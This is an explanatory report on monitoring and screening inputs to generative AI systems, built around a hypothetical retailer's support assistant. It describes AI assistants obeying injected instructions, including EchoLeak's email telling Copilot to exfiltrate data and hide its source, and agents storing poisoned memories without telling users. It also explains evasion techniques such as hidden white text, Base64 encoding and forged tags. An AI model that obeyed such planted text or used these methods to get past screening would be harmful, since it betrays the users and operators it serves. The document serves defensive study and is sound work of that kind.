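# Monitoring user input to generative AI systems: prompt injection, misuse and the limits of screening

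## What users put into a generative system, and why it is a risk

Operating data is everything an AI system receives while in use, as opposed to its training data. For a generative AI system, one that produces text, images or other content on request, this includes typed messages, uploaded files and anything the system looks up. Some people write messages to get around a system's rules, and outsiders hide instructions in documents they expect a system to read. The operator, the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it, has two related defences. Input monitoring means recording and examining inputs over time, across messages, sessions and accounts. Input screening means judging a single input, usually before the model acts on it, and allowing, flagging or blocking it.

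Operators monitored operating data long before generative AI, and the older version of the job is a good deal easier.

### From fixed fields to free text

An applicant for bank credit fills in a form with their age, income, years in their current job, existing debts and the amount they want, and a model turns these fields into a credit score. This model is an example of predictive AI. *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), a guideline on quality management for generative AI from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), defines predictive AI as machine learning that takes the features of an input and outputs a value of a kind fixed in advance.

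Monitoring such a system mostly involves routine checks. A blank income field is a missing value, and software can send the form back. An age of 212 is impossible, and an applicant of 25 with thirty years in the same job has given two values that are each possible but can't both be true. Drift, in which incoming data gradually stops resembling the training data, takes more work to spot. Suppose the bank trained its scorer on salaried employees and then starts advertising to students. Every form is valid, but the scorer is now rating people who were rare in its training data. An analyst can catch this by comparing each field's distribution this month with its distribution in the training set.

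Applicants may get a better score from a credit-scoring system by lying about their income, but the system can only output a score, whatever they type into the form.

According to AIST's guideline, a generative system outputs data with a high degree of freedom, and in many cases the input can change the function that the system performs. For example, a language model (a model trained to continue text) can answer a question and then translate an English sentence into Japanese without being reprogrammed.

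This makes inputs hard to check, because the operator can't write down what a valid input looks like. AIST describes the flexibility of natural-language prompts as boundless and considers it hard to define rigorously which prompts lead to trouble. Operators can impose conditions of use, but those conditions have to stay general and abstract. The credit scorer's checks don't help much either, because a free-text message has no blank fields or impossible values. Operators can still measure drift, but topics shift with every sale or postal strike, and a single hostile message can do damage without noticeably changing any average.

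The risk is greater because a small change to a generative model's input can produce output that is different in kind, whereas near-identical applications to a credit scorer should get near-identical scores. AIST raises this complication in its discussion of robustness. Repeating the same input may also produce different output, because the software draws each piece of text from a probability distribution. An operator who tries a suspicious message once and sees nothing happen has therefore learned little about what the message can do.

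The operator of a generative system usually did not build the model. The developer of a general-purpose model trains it for a wide range of uses without knowing the final ones, so an operator who wants a helpdesk gets a model that can also write poems, translate text and write code. AIST therefore treats restricting the unneeded functions as a main task of the software around the model.

### One sequence of tokens

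A hypothetical retailer has a support assistant that handles 1,000,000 messages a day. The assistant runs on an outside developer's language model. It reads order records and files that customers attach, and it can issue refunds.

Suppose a customer writes to a retailer that her kettle arrived cracked, and attaches a PDF of the seller's warranty. Before the model runs, ordinary software assembles its input. The software starts with the system prompt, which is the retailer's standing instructions on tone, permitted topics and the conditions for a refund. It then adds the customer's message, the order record it has looked up, and the text it has extracted from the warranty. AIST describes a component that does this, combining mainly the system prompt, the user's input, data retrieved from files, and replies from outside services.

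Next, a program called a tokeniser cuts the joined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The result is one long list, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. From this list the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list, and runs the model again on the longer list. Repeating these steps produces the reply to the customer. It can also trigger a refund, because the retailer's payment software pays out if the new tokens form a request in the format it accepts.

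The formula conditions on the tokens and their order. It has no term for who wrote each token or whether that person is entitled to give instructions. Text from the retailer, the customer and the kettle's seller is all in the same list, and all of it affects what comes next. Words in a picture can also work as a prompt, and AIST gives the example of a photographed blackboard with writing chalked on it.

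Developers put special markers around each part of the input to show its source, such as the system prompt or the user, and train the model to give some parts priority over others. But the markers are also tokens in the input. They affect the output only through tendencies the model learned in training, and no separate mechanism enforces the priority.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines what happens to these markers inside the model. Markers and style always go together in ordinary conversation data, where text with the user's marker looks like questions and text with the marker for the model's own reasoning sounds like analysis. To separate the two, the researchers took passages of web text that contained no instructions and made five versions of each, one per role marker. They trained a probe on these versions, a classifier that identifies from the model's internal state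 which role a piece of text has there. Although the probe could learn only from the markers, the researchers found that style and markers map onto converging internal features, and that style dominates when the two conflict. Injected text that imitated a role took on that role inside the model, along with its privileges.

This is a problem for the retailer, because anyone writing a warranty can imitate the style of a system prompt without access to the retailer's real markers. Still, a probe measures what the model represents, not how it acts, so an operator can't infer the success rate of attacks from this result.

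### Why the cure for databases does not carry over

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, a similar but older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web form asks for a surname and the program pastes the input into a query without checking it, someone can enter text that contains SQL, and the database will run it.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a query with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out which words are commands and which table to search. The program then supplies the surname separately, as a value for the slot. The query's structure is already fixed by then, so no surname can add a command to it.

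David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025, that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads people. He reports that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the problems are alike, and so expect a similar fix. But a parameterised query works against SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and values as different things, and a language model does not. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". An operator can label some of the text as data, or use a model trained to rank instructions above such text. These methods make a successful injection less likely, but they don't change how the underlying technology works, and he thinks it quite possible that nothing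 will ever remove the weakness altogether.

Another obstacle is that a customer's message, unlike a surname, needs to be a command. When the customer asks the assistant to send the replacement kettle to her office, the retailer wants the assistant to act on the request. AIST describes the user's text as entering the system as data and then, under the control of the system prompt, serving as processing instructions. A footnote compares this to LISP, a programming language in which a program can run its own data as code. An assistant that completely separated instructions from data therefore couldn't take requests. The retailer needs the assistant to follow the customer's instructions on certain matters and within certain limits, but to follow no instructions in the warranty.

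David C instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem. In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with privileges that an attacker without them can steer into using them on his behalf. The retailer's assistant fits this description because it can move money out of the retailer's account and a customer can't, so anyone who talks it into an improper refund is using its authority. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no way to repair the confusion itself. Operators should therefore reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an injection, and where a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

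This argument rests on how the models work, and it holds for as long as they work this way. An operator can't use it to estimate how likely a particular attack is to succeed. It is pressing because of the history of SQL injection, which by David C's account dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. By then SQL had become a core part of many websites, and few of them had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made SQL injection rare. He worries that firms are repeating the pattern by building generative AI into most of their applications.

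### Four kinds of hostile input

Prompt injection is input that makes a system follow instructions not authorised by the party entitled to instruct it. David C dates the term to 2022 and links to a post from that September by the programmer Simon Willison. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first among attacks on applications that use language models.

In direct prompt injection, the user enters the hostile text. Suppose one of the retailer's customers wants to return a coat long after the return period has ended, so he writes a message disguised as a change to the refund policy. If the assistant accepts it, he gets his money back. Here a user attacks an operator, as in the early cases. Perez and colleagues, for instance, showed that a user could divert applications built on the language model GPT-3 from their task or get them to reveal their instructions.

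In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places hostile text in content that the system reads. They observe that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person typing, and that individuals were mostly attacking their own sessions. That assumption fails once an application retrieves web pages or reads email.

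The seller of the cracked kettle could add a line to the warranty, in white type on a white page, telling any AI that reads it to describe cracks as normal wear. The customer, who has done nothing wrong and can't see the line, would get bad advice, and the retailer would get the blame. The seller would never have to touch the assistant. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were practical against Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools. In the chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on a web page took effect even when they were invisible to the person reading it. The paper compares processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code, and lists stolen data, fraud and falsified summaries among the possible results. The attacker needs little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it.

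Direct and indirect prompt injection are sometimes hard to tell apart. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a user copies text from an attacker's website, without noticing that it contains an injection, and pastes it into a chat. Because the user entered the text, it looks like a direct attack in the operator's records, and the operator may mistakenly suspend the victim's account.

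A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its developer has ruled out. Typically the user sets up a fictional scene in which the restrictions don't apply. For example, a customer of the retailer might invent a story about a pirate to get the model to write an obscene limerick. The user is again the attacker, but breaks the developer's rules, and the retailer is harmed mainly if the customer posts a screenshot.

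Misuse is the use of a system for a harmful purpose, with or without a jailbreak. For example, a customer politely reports that a parcel never came, although it did. He collects the refund and tries again the next week from another account. Like the man with the coat, he is after money that isn't his, but he supplies a false fact instead of trying to replace the assistant's instructions. The assistant does what the retailer set it up to do, and nothing in his message distinguishes it from an honest complaint. The victim here is the retailer, but in other cases it is an outsider, as when somebody uses an assistant to draft scam letters. AIST leaves malicious use largely out of its guideline, on the ground that a non-binding document can't restrain people who mean harm.

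Some failures look like attacks but involve no attacker. For example, a warehouse worker types a note into an order record asking a colleague to hold the refund until Friday, and an assistant that receives the note as input refuses the customer a refund. AIST classifies such harm as a safety issue and reserves the term "security" for harm caused by an attack. A monitoring team can't always tell the two apart from the text, because the worker's note and one planted by an attacker may be identical.

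Authors disagree on whether direct prompt injection and jailbreaking are different. The security chapter of AIST's guideline defines jailbreaking as prompt injection aimed at output that is improper on ethical, legal or other grounds. An earlier chapter uses "jail break" for a user's attempt to make the model disregard the system prompt and obey the user, which is what the man with the coat was doing. Greshake and colleagues likewise count getting around content restrictions as one use of prompt injection.

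The two are better kept apart because they break different people's rules, although in both cases a user's text outweighs text that should have priority, and the same phrasing may work for either. The limerick violates the developer's rules and would do so in any product that uses the same model. The refund for the coat violates only the retailer's rules. A filter that looks for forbidden content might catch the limerick, but it would let the refund through because the sentence confirming it contains nothing objectionable.

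## Listing the inputs, placing the checks and keeping records

An operator starts by listing every channel through which text, images or sound can enter the model's input. Of the troublesome text that reaches the retailer's assistant, the man with the coat types his into the chat, the kettle's seller puts his in a warranty, and the warehouse worker's note is in an order record. A filter on the chat box would examine only what the man types.

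### An inventory of channels

For each channel, the operator asks who can write to it, what the system can do after reading it, and whether the user would notice anything wrong. The last question matters because users may report strange text they see, but they will miss white type on a white page.

Suppose the retailer's assistant has gained some features. It now accepts photographs and voice messages, looks up product pages, queries the courier's tracking service, and keeps notes on each customer from one conversation to the next. Its inventory might look like this:

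| Channel | Who can write to it | What the assistant may do after reading it | Would the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | The customer, or whoever wrote the text or link she used | Answer, change an order, issue a refund | Usually |
| Attached file | Whoever made the file, such as the kettle's seller | Judge a warranty claim, issue a refund | Not if the text is hidden |
| Photograph or voice message | The customer, and anyone whose words appear in it | Accept that an item is damaged, issue a refund | Sometimes; faint writing is easy to miss |
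| Order record or product page | Staff, sellers, and customers who leave delivery notes or reviews | Recommend a product, apply a hold, issue a refund | No |
| Courier's tracking result | The courier, and senders who fill in parcel notes | Treat a parcel as lost, issue a refund | No |
| Stored memory | The assistant, drawing on any channel above | Any of these, in later conversations | Only if the retailer shows her the entries |

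A user's message is sometimes written by someone else. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The assistant receives this prompt as the user's own words, although the company wrote it and the user may never have read it.

The third column lists what the retailer expects to happen. Because the software joins all the text into one sequence, a line in a product review can also trigger a refund if the assistant can issue one in that conversation. A careful inventory therefore lists every tool the assistant can use while the text is in its input, including those unrelated to the text's subject.

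### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers an employee's questions by searching her mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending the employee a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

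The email stayed in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a work-related question. Copilot then retrieved it along with internal documents and, following the email's instructions, put sensitive material in a web address in its answer. The employee's software requested that address automatically, sending the material to the attacker without her clicking on anything. As far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to her employer would have prevented this.

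Anyone could write to this channel, and Copilot could read an employee's confidential files while the outsider's text was in its input. The employee was unlikely to notice, because the email also included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it as a source.

*EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), lists several defences in Copilot: a classifier that screened incoming text for injections, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a browser rule that restricted where images could come from. The attack got past all of them. Ravia explains that such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect because its instructions could easily pass for instructions to the employee. In his view, the sign of the attack was that text from outside the organisation directed the model to data from inside it. A classifier that reads only the email can't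 detect this because it has no information about what else Copilot will retrieve.

Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details on 11 June, and knew of no customer who had been attacked. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production system. However, only the researchers are known to have carried out the attack, so the case proves that it was possible but gives an operator no measure of how often such attacks occur.

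### Instructions planted in web pages

Scans of the public web come closer to answering that. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Software first picked out pages containing phrases common in known injections. Google's language model Gemini then judged whether each passage fit the subject of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the phrases appeared in research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

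Google sorted what remained by purpose. Some authors played pranks or added guidance for AI summaries, while others wanted assistants to promote their business or stay away from the site. A small number tried to steal data or delete files. This malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The post gives no absolute counts for the category, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases will miss new ones. Google judged the attacks unsophisticated and saw no significant number that used the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. It expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, since AI systems can now do more on an attacker's behalf.

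For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases and got 27,860 matches. Using automatic grouping and manual inspection, they confirmed 12,075 of these as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The sites' own operators had placed four-fifths of the injections. In the full dataset, which includes some found through two other search services, many of the instructions were attempts to stop AI crawlers from reusing content or to make bots reveal themselves. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser never displays.

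Only 13 injections in that larger set of 15,387 tried to extract data. But the researchers found that these injections, and those that tried to run commands, mainly targeted customer-support assistants, so the low number shouldn't reassure the retailer too much. Marketplace listings, job advertisements and similar material from third parties accounted for 17.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. A retailer that lets outside sellers write their own product pages is exposed to the same kind of injection on its own site.

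Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, by having 13 models summarise pages in 5,200 trials and counting how often a model complied with the injected instruction. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of the injections were crude and the models were only summarising pages, so these rates don't show how often a skilled attacker would succeed against an assistant that can spend money.

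Some people plant instructions meant for such assistants. Sewani collected examples from live websites for the security company Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They include instructions for an AI agent to make a $5,000 payment, delete files or hand over a secret access key. Others hardly look criminal, such as a request for a poem about corn. Sewani infers the intent of each text from its content and doesn't show that any agent obeyed one. He thinks templates shared between sites point to organised tooling, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

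### Poisoned memory

Most injections stop working when the conversation ends, but they can persist if the assistant has memory, because it saves some text and adds it to its input in later conversations. If it reads in the warranty that cracks are normal wear and saves this as a fact about kettles, next month's customers may get the same bad advice without attaching the warranty.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons were attempts at this. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or something similar. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, and whether they worked varied by assistant and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

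Controlled tests show that a determined attacker can do much better. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a single email planted a false memory in one personal assistant in 87.5% of 56 test cases and in another in 71.4%. An attack counted as successful if the assistant stored the memory, didn't reveal it to the user and later acted on it. Users are badly placed to catch this because, as the researchers explain, personal assistants usually hide their intermediate steps, often work in the background, and keep their memories in files or databases that few people open.

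Some published attacks would not work outside the laboratory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, delivered through web pages, because the assistant had to store the same text hundreds of times before the attack took effect. A memory system that discards duplicates would stop it.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection didn't cover memory poisoning. Given the first finding, the retailer can limit its assistant's memory to a preferred language and a preferred delivery day, each with a fixed set of values. Software can then check what the assistant saves in the same way it checks a form.

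An assistant that must remember free text needs other checks. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts these by whether they happen when the assistant stores an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before the entry affects a decision. Many depend on a trust score, but the source of that score may be unreliable. In an experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter accepted 54 poisoned entries with a perfect trust score of 1.0 because the prompts included justifications that manipulated the model's assessment of trust.

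*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a remedy, which is to cap the score by the reliability of the source:

trust = min(source score, content score)

Suppose the warranty's claim about cracks sounds authoritative and gets 0.95 for content, but files from unknown sellers get 0.2. The entry's trust is the lower score, 0.2, so more confident wording can't raise it. The text also has to keep that low score when a trusted component passes it on. Otherwise the assistant could summarise the warranty, save its own summary and treat it as coming from a reliable source.

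Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, sketches a simpler scheme for Forcepoint, in which fixed rules add points for risk. An unfamiliar contact adds 30, a contradiction with an existing memory adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as payment or vendor details adds 20. A warranty that gives a new address for refund claims, contradicting the one on file, would score 90 even before the system checks its source. The system would then reject or quarantine the entry, or ask the user to confirm it. Faizan demonstrates the idea only in a small simulation, and an operator would have to find suitable weights by testing.

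### Where a check can sit

The retailer can check each message before sending it to the model, so that the model never processes a blocked message. This adds the time of the check to the customer's wait. If the check takes 0.3 seconds and the model takes 2 seconds, the customer waits 2.3 seconds for a complete answer. The check also can't cover text that arrives after it finishes, such as a product page the assistant looks up while working on its answer.

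Running the check alongside the model reduces the wait to whichever takes longer, max(c, m), or 2 seconds in this example. However, the model may act before the check finishes. If a refund goes out after 0.2 seconds, a check that identifies the message as hostile after 0.3 seconds is too late to stop it. The retailer can let the model start writing but hold back the reply and any refund until the check finishes. An extra check then adds almost nothing to the wait, but the model uses some computing on messages that the retailer later blocks.

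Checks on tool results examine each document, web page or tracking record as it comes in, which gives a filter the chance to catch indirect injections. An assistant that makes four lookups one after another waits for four checks, or 1.2 seconds in all. Each check also usually covers one passage in isolation. On its own, an email asking for project files to be sent somewhere looks like ordinary office traffic, and EchoLeak exploited this. A check on the whole assembled input would have more evidence, including the fact that outside text and confidential files were about to be combined, but it would have to process more text and run again whenever something new arrived.

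The last position is the output. A check there can catch harmful results whatever their cause, including inputs that looked innocent. Chat services usually display a reply as the model writes it, so the retailer must either make customers wait while it checks the full text or check the reply in pieces and risk showing part of something it would have blocked. A filter on replies also comes too late to stop actions, so the retailer needs a separate check on each tool request before the payment software carries it out.

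Copilot's output filter checked for links to outside addresses but detected only some of the ways of writing them. An output filter has to cover every link format that the display software accepts, but different people may build the filter and the display software.

### Blocking and flagging

When a check finds suspicious input, the operator can block it or let it through and flag it for review. Blocking prevents harm if the check is right. If the check is wrong, an honest customer is refused for no obvious reason and may have no other way to get her money back. Flagging doesn't inconvenience her, but it prevents no harm until a member of staff reviews the input, and by then the refund may have gone out.

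The choice partly depends on how often the check is wrong. Khodayari and colleagues reviewed phrase matches in Common Crawl and found that more than half were not injections. Sewani complains that he and other security researchers explain these attacks with the same phrases they use to detect them. If the retailer sells a textbook on AI security, a filter that blocks on phrases alone might stop its assistant from reading the book's product page.

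The right response also depends on what happens if the attack succeeds. A wrong opening hour matters little, so the retailer can flag the message and move on. For a large refund, it makes sense to stop and ask. In between, the software can remove one suspicious passage from a document and let the assistant use the rest, or answer the customer normally while holding only the refund for a member of staff. These options spare most honest customers a refusal, although staff still have to work through the held refunds.

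### Normalising text and labelling its source

A computer can represent the same visible words in many ways. Letters from different alphabets can look identical, some characters take up no space on the screen, and a web page can store text in encoded form. A detector that has learned to recognize an attack in plain English may miss the same attack written in one of these ways. Reddy and Gujral therefore advise operators to look for encoded instructions before the model reads the text.

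Normalising means converting text to a standard form before a detector examines it, so that the detector reads what the model will effectively read. Software replaces equivalent characters with a single version, exposes invisible ones and decodes what it can. For images and audio, it first has to extract the words. If a detector checks only the text a browser displays while the model receives the whole file, most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found would reach the model unexamined.

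Normalising can also destroy evidence. White type on a white page is suspicious because of its colour, which a plain-text copy loses. The trials with page summaries support this, since models complied more often when they received plain text. The retailer should give the detector a normalised copy and keep the original, with its layout, for the model and for later investigation. Aggressive cleaning also damages legitimate text. A rule that replaces every unfamiliar letter with the nearest English one will garble the names of customers who write in Greek or Russian.

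Labelling means recording where each passage came from. In the kettle case, the software would mark the customer's message, the order record and the warranty separately, and note that the warranty is an outside file. Reddy and Gujral recommend wrapping outside content in tags and instructing the model to treat it as having no authority. Such tags have the same weakness as the developer's own markers. The software must also remove or neutralise any imitation of its tags within the outside text. Otherwise, the seller could add a closing tag to his warranty, and the model could treat the rest as the retailer's text.

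Ordinary software can also use the labels, without relying on the model. It can pass every outside file to a stricter detector, apply the source score to anything the assistant is about to save to memory, or identify a refund request that came after an unknown seller's PDF arrived. This works only if the label stays with the text through every copy, translation and summary.

### What to log

Suppose the kettle's buyer complains that the assistant wrongly refused her claim. An investigator who has only the chat transcript can see her request and the refusal, but not the warranty text that contains the reason for it.

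To reconstruct the case, the investigator needs the complete input that the software assembled, with the label for each passage. She also needs the reply, because running the model again may produce a different one. The log should identify the account, the conversation, the time, and the versions of the model and the system prompt, since either may have changed by the time anyone complains. It should include every request the assistant made to a tool and every result. For each check, it should record the score, the threshold and the detector's version as well as the decision, because "passed" alone doesn't show how close the detector came to raising an alarm.

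The software should write this record without relying on the model's output about its own work. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer omitted the malicious email from its sources because the email contained instructions to do so. A log of what the retrieval software fetched would still have listed the email.

Files and web pages need special care because their owners can change them. The seller can replace his warranty with a clean version an hour after the complaint. The retailer can store a copy of everything the assistant reads, or store only a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A hash takes up almost no space. An investigator can use it to confirm that a file she already has is the one the assistant read, but she can't recover the file from it.

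Some events happen on systems where the operator has no logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration in which hidden instructions in an email led ChatGPT's research agent to send data from the user's inbox to an outside address. The agent sent the data from the provider's computers, so the transfer might not appear in the user's browser or her employer's monitoring. An operator who uses an outside model or agent should find out in advance which records the provider keeps and how quickly it will hand them over.

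Faizan proposes storing each memory entry with its source, its creation time, and whether the user confirmed it. A poisoned entry may go unused for months, and by then the conversation that produced it may have disappeared from the logs. With this record, an investigator can still trace the entry and search for everything else that came from the same source.

### Privacy and retention

The retailer could afford to keep everything, so the limits on what it keeps are legal. At 20 kilobytes of text per message, a million messages a day come to 20 gigabytes, and six months of them to about 3.7 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

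Customers give a support assistant more personal information than their requests require. Someone returning a blood-pressure monitor may mention a heart condition, and someone who wants a parcel redirected may explain that she has left her husband. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an operator may collect only the personal data it needs for a specified purpose and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation also gives health data extra protection. People can ask for a copy of the data an operator holds on them and, within limits, have it erased. Security is a legitimate purpose for logging, but it doesn't justify storing every conversation indefinitely in case one turns out to be useful.

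The log is also an attractive target because it holds addresses, complaints and perhaps card numbers in one place, together with the text of attacks that worked. The retailer should restrict who can read it and remove card numbers and passwords from entries before saving them. It can replace names with codes and store the key separately, although the law still treats such records as personal data. Redaction may also remove text in which an attack was hidden.

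A practical compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The retailer might delete full conversations after 30 days, keep scores, decisions and file hashes for a year, and keep the complete record of any conversation under investigation until the case closes. The right periods depend on how long it usually takes to discover an attack. If customers tend to dispute refunds within six weeks, deleting conversations after 30 days can destroy the evidence before a dispute begins.

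### What standards and the law require

The technical documents largely agree on logging. In its baseline security requirements for AI, the European standards body ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, recommends recording each use of a model with its time, user, input and output. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard sets testable requirements for both input validation and logging. It treats outside content as untrusted and calls for software to normalise and screen it before it enters a prompt.

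AIST's guideline lists filtering input, which means checking what has arrived, separately from restricting it, which means limiting what can be sent. The retailer might accept only PDFs and photographs, limit their size, and offer buttons for the most common requests. An attacker can't write anything into a button labelled "Track my parcel". These restrictions bring back a little of the safety of the old credit form, but every button also takes away some of the flexibility for which the retailer bought a language model.

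The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. They will probably cover the bank's credit scorer but not the retailer's assistant, which is much harder to monitor. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act also requires security measures for these systems, including, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The Act sets no minimum retention period for a retailer whose system is not high-risk, but the retailer must still justify its chosen period to a data protection authority.

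## How detectors recognise an attack

Each check needs a detector, which is any rule, classifier or model that labels an input as an attack or ordinary use. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Neither rate is much use alone, because a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%.

Some detectors, such as rules, small classifiers and judging models, analyse the suspect text itself. Known-answer tests and repeated runs check how a model responds to the text, and probes measure the model's internal activations as it processes the text. Most published results come from fixed lists of known attacks. Attackers who adapt their text to a detector are often much more successful, so a high detection rate on these lists mostly shows that the detector recognises attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

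### Rules and signatures

A rule describes a pattern of characters, usually as a regular expression, which is a compact notation that can match many similar phrases. The retailer's software compares each input with a list of patterns, adds up points for those that match, and flags the input if the total is high enough. This takes very little computing, and staff can see exactly which patterns caused the flag. Rules work well against crude attacks that people copy from one another, like most of those in the web scans.

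In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of prompt-shield, a detection tool he develops, on 8,276 attack prompts from three outside collections that he hadn't used to design the rules. The rules flagged 64%, 55% and 85% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without such wording.

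A rule can allow for some rewording, but this can cause more false alarms. Munirathinam added a detector based on a method biologists use to compare gene sequences, which still finds a match when an attacker swaps in synonyms or inserts extra words. On one public test set, this raised the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.033 to 0.378 out of 1. On 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, the false alarm rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

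A signature is a stored example of a known attack. Exact comparison catches only exact copies, so most systems convert the user's prompt and the signature into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then measure how close the lists are. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method against jailbreaks. It compares a prompt with the three most similar jailbreaks in its store. If none matches closely, a language model checks the prompt for known jailbreak strategies. In a test with one target model, the two steps together flagged 93.1% of jailbreaks before the target model ran.

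The system can also add to its store during use by saving any jailbreak prompt that gets past the input check but is caught by a check on the reply. When the store started empty, the average detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. This is encouraging for a retailer whose attackers repeat themselves, but the system can save a new attack only after someone has been targeted with it.

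### Small text classifiers

To build a small classifier, a developer collects texts labelled as attacks or ordinary use and trains a compact language model until its scores fit the labels. The model converts each new input into a list of numbers and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. The software flags the input if the score exceeds a cut-off, often 0.5.

Meta's Prompt Guard is one such classifier, and its original version sorts text into benign, injection and jailbreak. Prompt Guard 2 comes in sizes of 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas even a small chat model has billions. The security company Protect AI built its detector from DeBERTa, a compact model for analysing text. PIGuard's developers designed it to avoid false alarms on harmless messages that contain words typical of attacks. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed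 all three detectors at between 0.011 and 0.014 seconds per input, so a customer wouldn't notice the delay.

Classifiers handle paraphrases better than rules do but depend heavily on their training data. For a comparison in *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on 500 clean news texts and 500 with injections. It raised no false alarms on clean texts from the same news collection, but it wrongly flagged 73% of clean texts from a hate-speech collection and 51% of sentences for grammar correction. The retailer should therefore test any classifier on its own customers' messages, including their typing errors and order numbers, before relying on a published false alarm rate.

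The setting can affect a detector's accuracy just as much. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a DeBERTa classifier on agents (assistants that use tools) doing banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. It raised false alarms on 62% of ordinary tasks. Because an alarm ended the run, the share of tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 38%.

Detectors also tend to miss particular kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard flagged every jailbreak built on either of two well-known templates, but none of those that hid their requests in Base64 encoding. Normalising the text first would give such a classifier a better chance of catching them.

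Long documents cause trouble for classifiers that accept only a limited amount of text. Zou and colleagues cut long inputs into pieces and flagged the whole document if the detector flagged any piece. Even a low false alarm rate then adds up. Suppose the rate is 1% per piece and the errors are independent. For a warranty of 20 pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

so the retailer would flag almost one clean warranty in five.

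### A second language model as judge

An operator can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge of whether an input contains an attack. The software sends the model a question followed by the suspect text, and the model outputs yes or no. The operator doesn't need to collect training examples, and the question can include the retailer's own rules. For instance, it can ask whether a customer's message is an attempt to change the refund policy, which could help with the man who wants to return his coat late. A judge suits attacks in unfamiliar wording, where the meaning in context matters more than the specific phrases.

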